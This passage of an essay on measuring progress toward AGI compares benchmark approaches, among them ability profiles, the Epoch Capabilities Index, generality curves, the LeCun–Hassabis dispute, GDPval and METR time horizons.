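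The zeros for long-term memory storage are the most striking result. This domain covers retaining recently learned information, for example by recalling a story after a delay or following a user's preference in later conversations. Developers often compensate by letting a model reread a very long record, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion" that hides the weakness. The dispute over harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 raised a similar issue. A user who wants an assistant to remember an instruction next week has little reason to care whether the network or a file of notes stores it. Hendrycks and colleagues make a stronger, practical objection that rereading fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. A tester could check whether that is still true of current systems.

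It is less clear that human domains are the right ones for machines, because they come from how abilities correlate among people, and machine abilities may divide differently. Ilić and Gignac expected their twelve tests to fall into four groups from the same theory, but found only one group, which combined knowledge with reading. Their reasoning tests were weak, so this is only modest evidence against copying the human list.

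### Comparing each ability with people

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a different list of ten abilities, including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowing what one knows). Shane Legg, a co-author, had earlier co-invented a measure that does not mention people, and he now also backs this one, which compares machines with people throughout.

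Burnell and colleagues would give a system and a large sample of adults the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions. The sample would represent the population, limited to adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each ability, the system's score would be the percentage of these adults it outperforms. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose its parts, which may not be separable anyway. So far they have drawn profiles only for imaginary systems, because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are largely missing.

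One of their imaginary systems beats the human median in all ten abilities, which is a much higher standard than matching an average person. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. If each pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed bell curves, one person in eleven would. A machine could therefore fail this standard and still have a better profile than most people.

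### Rating the tasks

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, starts by using written rubrics to rate how much each question demands of various abilities and kinds of knowledge. A question about drug interactions might demand a lot of medical knowledge but little reasoning. A model's ability on a scale depends on how high the demands can go before the model tends to fail. If a model can handle difficult reasoning but only basic medicine, the scales predict that it will get the drug question wrong and explain the failure by its limited medical knowledge.

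Unlike a general factor, the ratings do not depend on which other models took the test. They can also show that a benchmark is badly named, as when most questions on a "reasoning" test turn out to demand obscure facts.

Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to train a program that predicts whether a model will answer a new question correctly, including questions from new benchmarks. Microsoft Research, which took part, reported an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. Accuracy alone can overstate a predictor's skill, because always predicting success for a model that gets 80% of questions right would be correct 80% of the time. Still, predicting new results is a useful test of a profile, and neither Levels of AGI nor the ten-domain score has passed such a test. However, the scales depend on researchers having identified the demands that matter.

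### What averages hide

Profiles are hard to compare, so people average them, usually with the arithmetic mean. In that average, a high score can make up for any low one. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, penalizes low scores more, and the harmonic mean penalizes them even more.

| Ten domain scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
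| All ten at 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Five at 90, five at 10 | 50 | 30 | 18 |
| Five at 100, five at 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, so a measure should penalise imbalance. Fourati calculates a range of means, from arithmetic to harmonic, and averages them. On this measure GPT-5 falls from 58 to 24, and GPT-4 from 27 to 7. Fourati's figures differ slightly from those in the table of domains.

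These numbers depend on how zeros are handled. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its geometric mean zero, but Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of the full score, which gives 16. Replacing them with a hundredth would give about 39. Fourati also cites GPT-5's score of 10 to 18% on ARC-AGI-2 as support, because it is closer to 24 than to 58. But the two scales are unrelated, so there is no reason to expect their percentages to agree, and models have since passed 95% on ARC-AGI-2 without anyone showing that their profiles became balanced.

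The strict means also give absurd results for people. A blind professor might score zero for visual processing, and the geometric mean would then put the professor's general intelligence at zero. The right average depends on how far one ability can substitute for another in the work at hand, so no single formula suits all work. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total score of 90% but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the profile along with the total, which is better than relying on any of the means.

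### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Averages also break down when benchmarks saturate, because the models of 2020 and 2026 have hardly any useful tests in common. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* presents a way to link nearly 40 benchmarks on one scale. In essence, it gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and chooses the numbers that best fit

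expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 should score 27% on it, and one with a capability of 150 should score 73%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both of their tests.

Epoch AI chose the units of its scale arbitrarily, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a ten-point gain has no meaning outside the formula. Epoch calls its work an early attempt to stitch benchmarks together.

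The index works because benchmarks mostly rank models alike. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and the correlation was nearly as high for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, as for pairs from the same one. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering many years of models will correlate partly because almost any test ranks a model from 2025 above one from 2019. The index's correlation with individual benchmarks has a median of 0.90 but goes as low as 0.46, so it can be a poor guide to a particular skill. It is good for tracking overall progress over several years, but much less useful for finding out what a model cannot do.

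### Separating generality from capability

In 2021 José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a way to measure generality separately from capability. They plot an agent's success rate against task difficulty. The area under this curve is the agent's capability. The agent's generality is the reciprocal of the curve's *spread*. The spread is small if the agent succeeds at nearly all tasks up to some difficulty and fails at nearly all harder ones.

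Suppose difficulty runs evenly from 0 to 10. Agent A solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above. Agent B solves half of the tasks at every difficulty, perhaps because it can do all the verbal ones and none of the spatial ones. Agent C solves every task up to difficulty 2 and none above. If ψ(*h*) is the success rate at difficulty *h*, then

capability = ∫ψ(*h*) d*h*,

spread² = 2∫*h*ψ(*h*) d*h* − capability².

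| Agent | Average success | Capability | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| C | 20% | 2 | 0 |

An average cannot distinguish A from B, but the spread can. A and C are equally general, although A is much more capable. (The version of the formula that Dhar and colleagues print does not quite achieve this separation. It gives A a larger spread than C just because A's successes cover a wider range of difficulty.)

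The measure requires ranking all tasks by difficulty, but different tasks are difficult for people and for machines. A model that proves theorems but miscounts the objects in a picture looks like a specialist if tasks are ranked by how difficult they are for people, but might look quite general if they are ranked by how well machines usually do. Dhar and colleagues want difficulty to reflect the resources a task needs, which is more neutral but hard to calculate for most real tasks.

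### Whether general intelligence exists

The AI researcher Pei Wang would not accept any of these scores as a measure of intelligence. He defines intelligence, as quoted by Fletcher and Khan, as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter had called limits on resources superfluous in a definition, but Wang treats them as central. AIXI falls outside his definition because it has unlimited computing power. A search engine that stores more facts than any person knows is not intelligent by this definition unless it adapts.

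This is a reason to take the zeros for memory storage seriously, because a system that keeps nothing from its experience cannot adapt for long. But Wang's definition provides no scale, and a tester who wanted one would have to choose environments and limit resources, which is roughly what ARC-AGI-3 does.

Yann LeCun denies that general intelligence exists. In December 2025 he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised. His supporting calculation treats the optic nerve as a million fibres, each on or off, and a visual task as a rule that answers yes or no to every possible pattern. Three fibres give 8 patterns and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, while a million fibres give 2^(2^1,000,000) rules. A brain with 10¹⁴ connections, each described by 32 bits, can be in at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) states, so it can carry out only a vanishingly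 small fraction of those rules.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system must specialise to some degree under the no-free-lunch theorem, but argued that brains can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He pointed out that people have invented chess and built airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

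LeCun's calculation is correct, but it gives little reason to reject the ordinary idea of generality. Nearly all of the rules he counts have no pattern, so a system could follow them only by storing an answer for every possible picture, and nobody calls a person narrow for being unable to do that. Hassabis's appeal to what brains could learn in principle is also weak, because even a very simple computer with unlimited time and memory can compute anything computable. His examples are better evidence. LeCun later described the disagreement as largely one of vocabulary, and that seems right. Both accept that people are flexible but have limits, and they disagree about whether to call that "general".

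Dhar and colleagues propose evaluating models for generality without relying on the concept of intelligence. They argue that evaluators can measure how well a model does over a wide distribution of tasks, and update the tasks as uses change, without assuming that a hidden property causes success or that a permanent list of tasks reveals it. They also present a theorem that testing on *n* tasks instead of one shrinks the margin of error by a factor of about √*n*, so a hundred tasks would cut it to about a tenth.

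Much of this is sensible, and it would spare evaluators the argument about whether the general factor is deep or contingent. But the theorem assumes that future tasks come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and Dhar and colleagues do not say how to choose that distribution. To predict success at a task *outside* the distribution, an evaluator also needs some reason to expect abilities to carry over, which people who believe in a general ability were trying to supply. Dhar and colleagues also define generality in two ways. They first call it average performance, and then argue, following Hernández-Orallo, that an average is inadequate without the curve behind it.

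### Measuring paid work

Evaluators can use the existing distribution of tasks in people's jobs. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", and its GDPval dataset, like Nilsson's employment test, takes its tasks from real occupations. VentureBeat reports that GDPval-AA, a version run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, covers 44 occupations in nine industries and requires models to produce the documents, slides and spreadsheets that professionals make. Graders compare two models' work blind, and the results are converted into ratings like Chatbot Arena's.

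When the firm introduced this test, GPT-5.2 led with 1,442 points and Claude Opus 4.5 had 1,403. On the usual scale, a 39-point lead means winning about 56% of comparisons. These ratings compare models only with one another, but OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat experienced professionals in about 71% of GDPval comparisons. Leading models have improved considerably since then.

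METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's *time horizon*. *AGI Progress Journal* (2026), a personal newsletter, reports METR's February 2026 figures as 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.6 hours for GPT-5.2. A horizon of 14.5 hours means that the model fails at half of the tasks that take a person that long, though it may finish the others much faster. In effect, METR plots Hernández-Orallo's curve with human working time as the measure of difficulty and reports where the curve crosses 50%.

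GDPval covers many subjects, but most of its tasks require a self-contained piece of office work. METR's tasks are longer but come mainly from software work. Even within software, progress on one kind of test does not guarantee progress on another. GPT-5.3-Codex did far better than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, but its time horizon on METR's tasks was four minutes shorter.

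Both measures are more useful to an employer than a puzzle score, but a system can be useful without being broadly capable. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone generates billions of dollars without being intelligent. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a threshold based on half of all jobs, weighted by money. That weighting excludes raising one's own children, and it can give one well-paid specialist more weight than several cleaners. The weights are public and suitable for forecasting AI's effects on the economy. They are less suitable for measuring generality, because a score raised by training on examples from all 44 occupations would be poor evidence of how the model would do in another occupation.
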